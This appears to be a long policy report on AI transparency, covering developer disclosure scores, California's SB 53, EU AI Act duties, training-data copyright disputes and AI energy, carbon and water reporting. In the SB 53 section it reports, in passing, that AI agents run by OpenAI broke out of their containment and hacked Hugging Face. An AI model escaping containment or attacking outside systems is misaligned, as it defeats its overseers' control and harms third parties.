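A system card covers the product people use, including the model, its filters and its standing instructions. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the cards for leading models now often exceed a hundred pages. They typically report tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and describe the safeguards. OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used in its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

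In a safety framework, a developer names the abilities it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and commits to specific safeguards for any future model that crosses one. Anthropic published the first prominent framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. A framework gives outsiders a standard to judge the developer by, although the developer writes it and can revise it.

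Developers adopted all four kinds of document voluntarily, so they could delay or skip them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google released the model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its earlier promises.

### Public registers of government algorithms

Citizens often need something more basic from public bodies, which is a list of the algorithms in use. The Netherlands opened a public Algorithm Register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits affair. Each entry names the responsible body and describes the algorithm's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses and the role of staff in decisions. The register passed a thousand entries in 2025, but that number does not show how many algorithms are missing. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which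 checks government spending and performance, published a survey of 70 central government organisations. They reported 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register.

Britain has had a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, since 2021. Each record contains a short plain-language summary and a longer technical section. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, with exemptions for matters such as national security. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that public bodies had published only 33 records by January.

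Both counts are more than a year old and the registers have grown since, but they show that a duty to register achieves little unless someone checks for omissions. The bodies with the most embarrassing systems have the most reason to leave them out. A benefit claimant also cannot learn from a register entry that the model has scored her application.

### What thirteen developers disclosed

The most detailed measurement of company disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a company a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Of these indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing), 30 cover the model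 and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects afterwards.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two team members independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company saw its first score and could correct it or disclose more, which raised scores by about 10 points on average.

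| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Researchers |
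| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | 14 | Researchers |

(Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

Companies scored lowest on disclosing the properties of their training data, averaging 15%. Eight of the 13 scored zero, not disclosing even the dataset's size. Averages were also low for data on how people use the model (25%), computing (26%) and the model's reach and effects (29%). Ten companies disclosed none of the main environmental figures. Companies were much more open about their acceptable-use policies (69%).

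Test results were common but hard to check. Twelve companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at launch. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

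Developers can release a model's weights, the internal numbers that let anyone run it, without being open about how they made the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released weights but scored below the average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

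IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business, but IBM's position is unusual. It sells mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the model's risks and want assurance about them, and it says the model it reported on cost about $10 million. A developer that spends far more to stay ahead of its rivals has more to lose by describing its methods.

### How much of the fall is real?

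The average transparency score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but about two-thirds of the fall comes from a change in the companies scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and several high scorers from 2024 were no longer included. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from about 55 to about 49.

The researchers also changed the questions. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically targeted in the later stages of training. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. This probably lowered their scores, since companies that wrote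 their own reports averaged 54 and the others 25, though some of that gap may exist because secretive companies are less willing to write reports.

Even so, some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, the computing used and the resulting carbon emissions, but it disclosed none of these for its newer model. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. The index does not show how many points companies lost for these changes. IBM and Writer became much more open over the same period.

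No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the scores describe companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before most legal duties to disclose took effect.

### California's SB 53 and its first year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

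The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It therefore doesn't cover a biased lending model, however many people the model affects.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to verify it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

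SB 53's incident-reporting duty had a serious gap in the law's first year. AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said this did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, which excludes many of the near misses that regulators could learn most from.

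Staff can also reveal hidden problems, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the California law narrowed which employees it protects for doing so. Winshell's earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), describes how lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies.

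California officials now want to go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November 2026 for baseline standards written by the state, independent testing and wider incident reporting. The legislature has not yet enacted them.

### EU duties and labels on AI-generated content

In the EU's AI Act, "general-purpose AI model" means roughly the same as "foundation model". Developers of these models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give usable information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers fill in an official template for the summary, listing the main datasets and the websites from which they collected the most material. A writer can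 learn from the summary that a developer copied a particular large website, but usually not whether the copy included her book.

Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Of the 13 companies in the index, seven signed the whole code, xAI signed part of it, and five, including Meta, did not sign. Most of the documentation the Act requires goes to regulators and business customers. Wan and colleagues expect the training-data summary to do the most to improve public scores.

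Labels can help people tell synthetic material from a real photograph or recording, but they don't show how a developer built or tested the model. The AI Act requires developers of generators to make synthetic material detectable and deployers to disclose deepfakes. California's SB 942 covers images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must embed hidden marks, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool.

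| Duty | Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| EU fines for breaking those duties | The same developers | 2 August 2026 |
| California safety frameworks and incident reports (SB 53) | Mainly large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
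| California summary of training data (AB 2013) | Developers of generative AI offered in the state | 1 January 2026 |
| EU labelling | Developers and deployers | 2 August 2026, with a few extra months to mark output from existing generators |
| California labelling (SB 942) | Developers of large image, video and audio generators | 2 August 2026 |

The EU's July 2026 postponement for high-risk systems did not extend to the duties for general-purpose models.

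### Trade secrets and security

Companies most often defend secrecy by citing competition. In the 2025 index, Anthropic described the information as "proprietary" for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued more specifically that rivals could work out its approach by combining the number of computing operations with other details, such as the model's architecture.

The trade-secret claim is plausible for the details of a training method, which cost a great deal to discover and little to copy. It is much less convincing for error rates by group or the number of people who use a product. Some companies have also disclosed information that their competitors call too sensitive. DeepSeek reported the hardware and time it used for its final training run, and IBM and Writer reported total costs. A company that claims a trade secret should therefore have to explain how a rival could use the specific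 figure.

Security is a good reason to withhold instructions for getting past a safeguard, or the detailed results of a test on biological weapons. Google argues that disclosing its sources of training data would help attackers plant corrupted material in them. That risk is real for a live website that the company will copy again, but smaller for a dataset that no longer changes. Companies can usually publish general information about security. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much reduces security little or not at all.

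### Privacy and gaming

Privacy is a strong reason not to publish people's conversations or a training set that contains their personal details, but companies can still publish totals. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations grouped by topic, which shows what people use Claude for without exposing individual users. Yet no company in the index gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, though such statistics need not identify anyone.

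Public bodies and banks often worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. The concern is reasonable when people can change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. If a tax office announced that it checks only claims above €5,000, fraudsters would claim €4,999. But a loan applicant who learns that debts count against her and pays them off becomes a safer borrower, which is what the bank wants. The risk of gaming also doesn't justify hiding the use of a factor that people can't readily change, such as citizenship in the Dutch model.

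A model trained on published test questions can score well by memorising the answers, so developers can keep some questions private. They can still disclose how far their training data overlapped with the published ones.

Companies can also game disclosure. For the 2025 index, the researchers supplied an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed their format. This made the answers easier to compare, but a company could learn to write whatever earns the point. The index measures whether a company has disclosed something, and checking whether the disclosure is true requires an audit.

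### Lawsuits over training data

Legal risk probably explains much of the secrecy about training data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) reports dozens of pending US lawsuits over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission, and summarises three trial-court rulings. In a case against Anthropic, the judge held that training on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Another judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it had presented no meaningful evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. In the third case, the court rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research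 tool.

The outcomes depended on where the copies came from and how the product affected the market. A copyright owner often can't find out where the copies came from without suing, which many artists can't afford. Avoiding lawsuits is therefore a poor public reason for secrecy, because secrecy protects the developer from people who may have a valid claim. Developers can fairly object that disclosure could also attract weak claims, which are expensive to defend against even if the training was lawful.

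### Does the information exist?

California's AB 412 would have let copyright owners find out, without going to court, whether an AI developer had used their works. Under the version of 11 June 2026, an owner could send a developer the registration numbers of her works. The developer would have 30 days to search its training data and other records, including for altered copies, and tell her which works it had used. An owner who got no answer could sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or her actual losses. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, so a developer 100 days late could owe one owner $100,000. The bill's author later agreed to give developers 30 days' notice to correct a violation before an owner could sue.

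The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (Techdirt, 2026) that developers could not comply with the bill. It points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and that owners can register some works without giving the public a copy to view, so developers have nothing to compare billions of web pages with. The group also warns that large companies could afford to try, while small developers and volunteers might give up.

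This is a strong objection to making developers keep a complete list of registered works, which is how the article describes the bill. It is weaker against the June version, which requires a search only after an owner has identified herself and her works. Even so, a developer may not have kept all of its data, and it would need a copy or description of a work to search for it. The bill did not require owners to send a copy in a form suitable for training. Industry opponents also objected that penalties could accumulate over honest mistakes.

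The Judiciary Committee passed AB 412 by 12 votes to 0 in June, but according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, the Senate's Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August 2026, so it did not become law. Copyright owners in California must rely on the general summary that AB 2013 requires, which does not show whether a developer used a particular work.

Information can also be missing because another company has it. IBM and Writer said they lacked data on how intensively their business customers use their models. The index gives credit for such an answer if the developer names who holds the information. That seems a sensible rule for regulators too, since they would then know whom to ask next. It would also discourage developers from leaving figures uncollected because they do not want to publish them.

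### Showing more to regulators and researchers

Many of these objections are to publishing the material, and they are weaker if fewer people see it. Under tiered access, the public gets a summary, business customers get what they need to use the model safely, approved researchers get data or special access, and regulators can see confidential records. The EU's documentation duties already work partly this way. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

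Researchers' access to models still depends mostly on the developer's goodwill. Five companies in the index disclosed that they give outside researchers free use of their models. Only Amazon and IBM reported whether they provide more specialised access and to roughly how many people. A company that chooses which researchers get access can favour friendly ones. The EU's Digital Services Act handles this better for large online platforms, because a regulator decides which researchers qualify for access to data.

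Tiered access requires people without access to trust those who have it. Those with access may tolerate a harm they can see, as judges did in the Dutch benefits affair. A regulator can reduce that risk by publishing its conclusions without the confidential details. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised report on the critical incidents it learns of. Under the current definition of a critical incident, the report would not have to include an incident like the Hugging Face hack.

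## How much energy, carbon and water does AI use, and who reports it?

Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed none of the main environmental figures, so most estimates of AI's footprint come from outsiders. The most reliable global figures cover data centres, which also run email, video streaming and business software. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and could use 3% by 2030, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited in *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (Sainte-Marie, Simmet and Terrier, 2026). In an earlier report, the IEA estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), resulting in emissions of about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂).

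AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use, and nobody meters it separately. Associated Press' *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (2026) gives 1.5% of the world's electricity as the share used by data centres "needed to fuel AI", which could leave readers thinking that AI uses all of it. In 2025, the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated from chip production figures that AI drew up to a fifth of data centres' power at the end of 2024 and might draw nearly half by the end of 2025. A share between a fifth and a half would be 0.3% to 0.75% of the world's electricity.

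Better estimates will be hard to get. Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) notes that researchers who can estimate a site's emissions can't always tell whether its servers are running AI or streaming films. Sainte-Marie and colleagues add that AI is becoming harder to distinguish from other computing because companies now build it into so many ordinary programs and devices.

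### The arithmetic of a training run

Anyone who knows a few facts about a computing job can estimate its energy use and emissions:

energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours × overhead factor

carbon = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

The overhead factor, or power usage effectiveness, is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A factor of 1.2 means for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) the computers use, cooling, power conversion and lighting use another 0.2 kWh. Carbon intensity is the CO₂ emitted per kWh, which is high where power stations burn coal and low where they use nuclear, wind or water power.

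Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each drawing 0.7 kilowatts, for 90 days (2,160 hours). The chips use 10,000 × 0.7 × 2,160 = 15.1 million kWh. If overhead adds 20%, the site uses about 18.1 million kWh, roughly what 6,700 typical British homes use in a year. If the grid emits 0.35 kg of CO₂ per kWh, training emits about 6,350 tonnes of CO₂.

Water needs two terms, because a data centre uses it in two places:

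water = computing energy × on-site litres per kWh + total energy × power-station litres per kWh

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and most power stations that run on steam also need water for cooling. If the site in the example uses 0.4 litres per kWh and the power stations use 2 litres, the run uses 6 million litres on site and 36 million at the power stations. A company that reported only its on-site water use would leave out about 86% of the total.

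Estimates of the water consumed in generating electricity for data centres vary widely. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023 and some 800 billion litres through their electricity. The IEA's estimate for all the world's data centres, including power generation, was only about 560 billion litres a year. The estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat hydroelectric dams, whose reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation and often also supply farms and towns.

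A yearly total is also a poor measure of local harm, because using a million litres of water matters far more in a dry town in August than in a wet one in January. An operator can improve its overhead factor by using more water, because evaporative cooling generally needs less electricity than mechanical chilling. A company that publishes only the overhead factor may therefore look efficient while it strains the local water supply.

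### What the estimate includes

The 6,350-tonne figure depends on choices a company can make without saying anything false. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | Electricity | CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 GWh | 6,350 tonnes |
| Overhead factor of 1.7 | 25.7 GWh | 9,000 tonnes |
| Count the whole server, at 1.2 kW per chip | 31.1 GWh | 10,890 tonnes |
| Add experiments and failed runs worth half the final run | 27.2 GWh | 9,530 tonnes |
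| Add manufacture, at 500 kg per chip spread over four years | 18.1 GWh | 6,660 tonnes |
| Low-carbon grid (0.05 kg per kWh) | 18.1 GWh | 910 tonnes |
| Coal-heavy grid (0.7 kg per kWh) | 18.1 GWh | 12,700 tonnes |
| Certificates bought for all the electricity | 18.1 GWh | 0 tonnes |
| Add a year of inference, at a billion prompts a day and 0.3 watt-hours each | 127.6 GWh | 44,700 tonnes |

Developers usually report only the final training run, although they try out many smaller models first and restart runs that fail. Morrison and colleagues measured the impact of this development work for a series of open language models, and reported in 2025 that it was about half that of the training itself. The table uses that proportion, but a company that experiments more could easily exceed it.

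Manufacturing makes up a larger share of emissions as electricity gets cleaner. In the example, it emits about 300 tonnes, which is a small share of the total but would be a quarter on the low-carbon grid. Making chips also takes minerals and very pure water, which a carbon figure doesn't include.

For a popular model, inference can use far more electricity than training. At a billion prompts a day and 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) each, answering prompts would use as much electricity as the training run in about two months. For a specialised model that few people use, training could account for most of the electricity use for years.

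A company's reported carbon emissions depend most on whether it uses the emissions of the local grid or counts the certificates it has bought. A wind farm can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, separately from the electricity, and the buyer can count a megawatt-hour of its own consumption as carbon-free. Standard accounting rules accept both methods. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 lists training emissions of 11,390 tonnes by the local-grid method and zero after counting Meta's purchases of renewable energy.

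A long-term contract that gets a new wind farm built cuts emissions, but buying a certificate from a fifty-year-old dam probably changes nothing. Solar power generated at noon also does not power chips at night. The local-grid figure is therefore the better guide to the emissions that training caused. If a company publishes only the figure adjusted for its clean-power purchases, readers cannot judge those purchases.

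### What developers have disclosed

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) checked what developers had published about 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. They counted a disclosure as direct if the developer gave a figure for energy or emissions, even an estimated one, and as indirect if the developer released the model's weights or enough detail about its computing for outsiders to make an estimate.

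No developer directly disclosed its models' environmental impact before 2019, and only 17% of the models up to 2018 came with usable indirect information. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, when developers of 10% of that year's models gave some figures, then fell sharply as companies began selling their models and stopped describing how they had trained them. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models came with neither direct nor indirect disclosure.

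They also examined which models people used, with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many models. Of the 20 most used models in May 2025, one had direct disclosure (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) and three had indirect disclosure. Measured in tokens, 84% of use went to models with no disclosure, 14% to those with indirect disclosure and 2% to the one with direct disclosure. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the public, but people who use the ChatGPT app are also using models with little or no disclosure, so the overall share without disclosure may well be higher than 84%.

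Published figures for AI's energy use vary widely. Answering 1,000 queries took between 0.06 Wh for a tiny text model and 3,426 Wh for a large one, Command-R Plus, counting only the energy used by the chips. For training, Luccioni and colleagues put the top of the range at 3,500 MWh, for Llama 4 Scout. The true range is wider, because the chip-hours on Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 imply that training it took about 27,500 MWh before any overhead.

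### How "3 watt-hours per query" spread

Journalists had almost no data on AI's energy use, so they relied on one weak estimate. In early 2023, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. Hennessy was talking about financial cost and had no connection to OpenAI. That October, a researcher applied his ratio to a figure of 0.3 Wh per search from a 2009 Google blog post and estimated that each exchange used about 3 Wh.

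Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025. Of these, 53% gave the 3 Wh figure or said that a ChatGPT query used ten times as much energy as a search, and another 22% gave some other precise number. Only 5% called for caution or more transparency.

Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one unusually demanding procedure, an automated search for a better model design, could emit 284 tonnes of CO₂, or as much as five cars in their lifetimes. Journalists took this as the emissions from training any AI model, although the same study included jobs that emitted less than 12 kg. Some large models have since exceeded the 2019 estimate. Google reported about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, over four times that estimate, and the figure for Meta's Llama models is 11,390 tonnes, about 40 times the estimate.

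Companies often repeat that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10%. Luccioni and colleagues traced this claim to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group, which based it on experience with clients and did not publish a calculation. Savings in particular projects may be real, but scaling them up to the whole world ignores how people respond when something becomes cheaper.

Missing data leads to estimates that are too high as well as too low, and developers are among those harmed when the public believes one that is too high. A company with a good figure could correct such an estimate by publishing the figure and how it was calculated.

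### Estimating emissions from the outside

When developers release some details about a model, researchers can estimate the missing figures. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated training emissions for 5,227 models, each downloaded more than 5,000 times from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The company has offered developers a field for reporting emissions since 2022, but they have filled it in for fewer than 0.2% of entries.

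Wang and colleagues used reported emissions or energy where they existed. Otherwise, they estimated how many arithmetical operations the training took and worked forwards from there. In simplified form,

carbon ≈ (operations ÷ chip speed) × power per chip × overhead factor × allowance for lost time × carbon intensity.

The number of chips doesn't affect the total, because twice as many chips would finish in half the time. The allowance covers restarts, debugging and warm-up. For example, suppose a run takes 10²⁴ operations on chips that each perform 312 trillion operations a second and draw 0.4 kW. The run needs about 890,000 chip-hours. With an overhead factor of 1.2, no lost time and emissions of 0.35 kg per kWh, it uses 427,000 kWh and emits about 150 tonnes.

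This basic formula assumes that a chip working at 40% of its full speed also draws 40% of its full power. But a chip waiting for data can still draw much more than 40% of its full power. If the chip drew full power throughout, the same run would emit about 374 tonnes. Energy measurements avoid this problem, which is a strong reason to ask developers for them.

Training all 5,227 models emitted about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000, or roughly what 42,000 cars emit in a year. That is a small fraction of the 180 million tonnes from data centres worldwide, but it covers only the training of popular open models, excluding inference and every closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The emissions are very concentrated, since Meta's 11,390 tonnes for one model family equals nearly a fifth of the total. Reports from a few dozen large developers could therefore cover most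 training emissions without burdening the thousands of people who publish small models.

### What companies say about a single prompt

In mid-2025 several developers published figures for their own products.

| Company | What it reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (June 2025) | An average ChatGPT query: 0.34 Wh and about 0.3 ml of water | Carbon, the method, and what "average" covers |
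| Mistral (July 2025) | A 400-token answer: 1.14 g of CO₂ and 45 ml of water. Training Mistral Large 2 and 18 months of use: 20,400 tonnes and 281 million litres | Electricity use and users' own devices |
| Google (August 2025) | The median text prompt to its Gemini app: 0.24 Wh, 0.03 g of CO₂ and 0.26 ml of water | Training, images, video and water used by power stations |

OpenAI's and Google's figures suggest that the 3 Wh estimate was about ten times too high for an ordinary text prompt by 2025. The estimate may have been more accurate in 2023, because Google reported that the energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in one year.

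Google's method was the most detailed. Besides the AI chips, it included idle machines kept ready for busy periods, the servers' other processors and the building's overhead. Counting only active AI chips would have given 0.10 Wh instead of 0.24. However, Google reduced its carbon figure to reflect its clean energy purchases. At 0.35 kg of CO₂ per kWh, 0.24 Wh would cause about 0.08 g of CO₂, excluding emissions from making the chips.

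The table's figures for Mistral and Google can hardly be compared, even though a Mistral answer is listed as emitting 38 times as much carbon as a Gemini prompt and using 173 times as much water. Mistral's assessment, carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, covered far more of the life cycle than Google's, including the manufacture of servers. It also measured an answer of a fixed length, whereas Google reported the median prompt. A buyer who chose Google because of these figures could be rewarding it for measuring its impact more narrowly rather than for having a cleaner product.

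A median also doesn't reflect heavy use. If nine prompts take 0.24 Wh each and the tenth takes 10 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh but the mean is 1.2 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss four-fifths of the electricity. This matters more now that people give long tasks to AI agents, which may call a model hundreds of times per task. Sainte-Marie and colleagues warn that a per-query figure applies only to a specific type of query on a specific system, and that generating an image can take several orders of magnitude more energy than a simple text query.

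AI's total energy and water use can rise even while the amount used per prompt falls. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, though that figure covers all their computing, not only AI. A town that must supply a data centre with power and water needs to know that site's total use, which per-prompt figures can't provide.

### The UN's appeal and the EU's rules

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative on 23 June 2026. He asked AI companies to measure and disclose their carbon emissions, water use and land use, and to commit to running their sites on renewable electricity by 2030. Data centres are still far from that target. Renewables supply 27% of their electricity, compared with about 30% from coal, 26% from natural gas and 15% from nuclear power, according to IEA figures reported by Associated Press.

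The UN cannot compel companies to answer. Sainte-Marie and colleagues think highly ambitious international regulation is unrealistic for now, and prefer labels, shared indicators and voluntary groups. France and two UN agencies launched one such group, the Coalition for Sustainable AI, in February 2025. It offers tools for measuring a system's footprint. Common methods would make figures like Google's and Mistral's comparable, but a voluntary group cannot bind developers that decline to join.

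The EU has binding rules for both data centres and AI models. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report their energy use, water use, waste heat and use of renewables every year. Operators first reported in September 2024. The European Commission collects the figures in a database but publishes them only in aggregate, so residents can't use it to look up a nearby data centre.

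The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to include each model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation. Developers who did not measure consumption may estimate it from the computing used. They have to show the figure only to the AI Office, on request, and they do not have to document water use or emissions. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the most capable. The EU therefore collects roughly the right information about electricity but gives buyers and residents very little of it.

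### California's emissions reports

California's SB 253 requires public reports about companies instead of buildings or models. It applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the categories in the law:

- Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as a gas turbine at its data centre.
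- Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, from its suppliers to its customers.

The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026. According to Marketplace, the requirement affects about 2,500 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had published a carbon report before.

The day before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a challenge by business groups. It let the Scope 1 and 2 reports go ahead but held that the Scope 3 requirement, due to start in 2027, probably violates the right to free speech by forcing companies to speak. It reached the same view of SB 261, a separate law that would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their financial risks from climate change. Both requirements are on hold, though the court has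 not finally struck them down, and the state could appeal to the Supreme Court.

The loss of Scope 3 matters more for AI than for most industries. In the loan example, the bank's lending model runs in a rented data centre, so the emissions from its electricity usually count under the data-centre company's Scope 2 and the bank's Scope 3. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company is in the same position, and could file an accurate report that leaves out almost all the emissions from training and running its models. Emissions from making its chips also fall under Scope 3.

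The cloud company must still report the electricity, so the emissions are counted, but within a single total for everything its servers do. Masanet told Marketplace that most or all technology companies' environmental reports have no separate line for AI. Requiring one would do more to reveal AI's footprint than the reports now due, and would not depend on the Scope 3 rules.

### California's data-centre laws

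The Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 222* (2025) describes a California bill that would have made developers publicly report the energy used to train each model. CalMatters (2025) reports that the bill stalled in a Senate committee and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a separate bill on water reporting, saying he was reluctant to burden data centres "without understanding the full impact on businesses".

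A year later, on 21 September 2026, Newsom signed seven data-centre laws. KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development* notes that opposition had grown in the meantime and that local governments across the state were considering bans or pauses. Some of the laws require information and others require money.

| Law | Main duty to disclose | Main duty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1577 | Energy use, peak load, overhead factor and fuel burned on site | None |
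| AB 2619 | Expected water use, then actual use each time a licence is renewed | None |
| AB 2469 | Water supply assessment and projected use; a drought plan from 2028 | Full cost of the water infrastructure a project needs |
| SB 886 | Applications for the same project elsewhere | Transmission upgrades, and a fee for leaving early |
| AB 2383 | – | Added costs of generating electricity |
| SB 1168 | – | None yet; regulators must study fairer rates |
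| SB 887 | No blanket exemption from environmental review | Projects that want faster court review must show they will not shift costs to other customers |

The energy figures go mainly to officials. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), data centres with a capacity of 10 megawatts or more must report to the state's Energy Commission at least once a year, with most figures broken down by month. The commission will publish only anonymised totals. A company that applies to build a data centre must also give the local authority its expected energy use and noise levels. Officials may not release any of this in a way that reveals a particular customer's energy use. If one AI company occupies a whole site, publishing the site's total would reveal that company's use, so the public may learn the least about the largest AI facilities.

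Industry groups had opposed AB 1577 as burdensome and a security risk. Detailed monthly data on one site's power supply might help an attacker, but a yearly total seems unlikely to. The law also does not restore the duty on developers, so officials will learn how much a building uses but not which models it ran.

The water rules are stricter in one way and weaker in another. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026), owners of data centres of any size must give their water supplier and the city or county an estimate of water use that includes the busiest day and month, which the supplier needs to plan for a drought. When they renew a business licence, they must report the previous year's use. A false statement is perjury. But the final law does not mention indirect water use. The Department of Water Resources' *Legislative Snapshot* (2026) shows that in May the bill still required owners to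 include it. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, called that requirement novel. Without it, the reports could omit most of the water a data centre's operation requires, although the on-site figure matters most to its neighbours.

AB 2619 does not require cities to publish the figures either, and some cities have kept them secret. The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, sued a newspaper to avoid releasing Google's water use, which it called a trade secret. The city gave up in December 2022, and the records showed that Google's data centres had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

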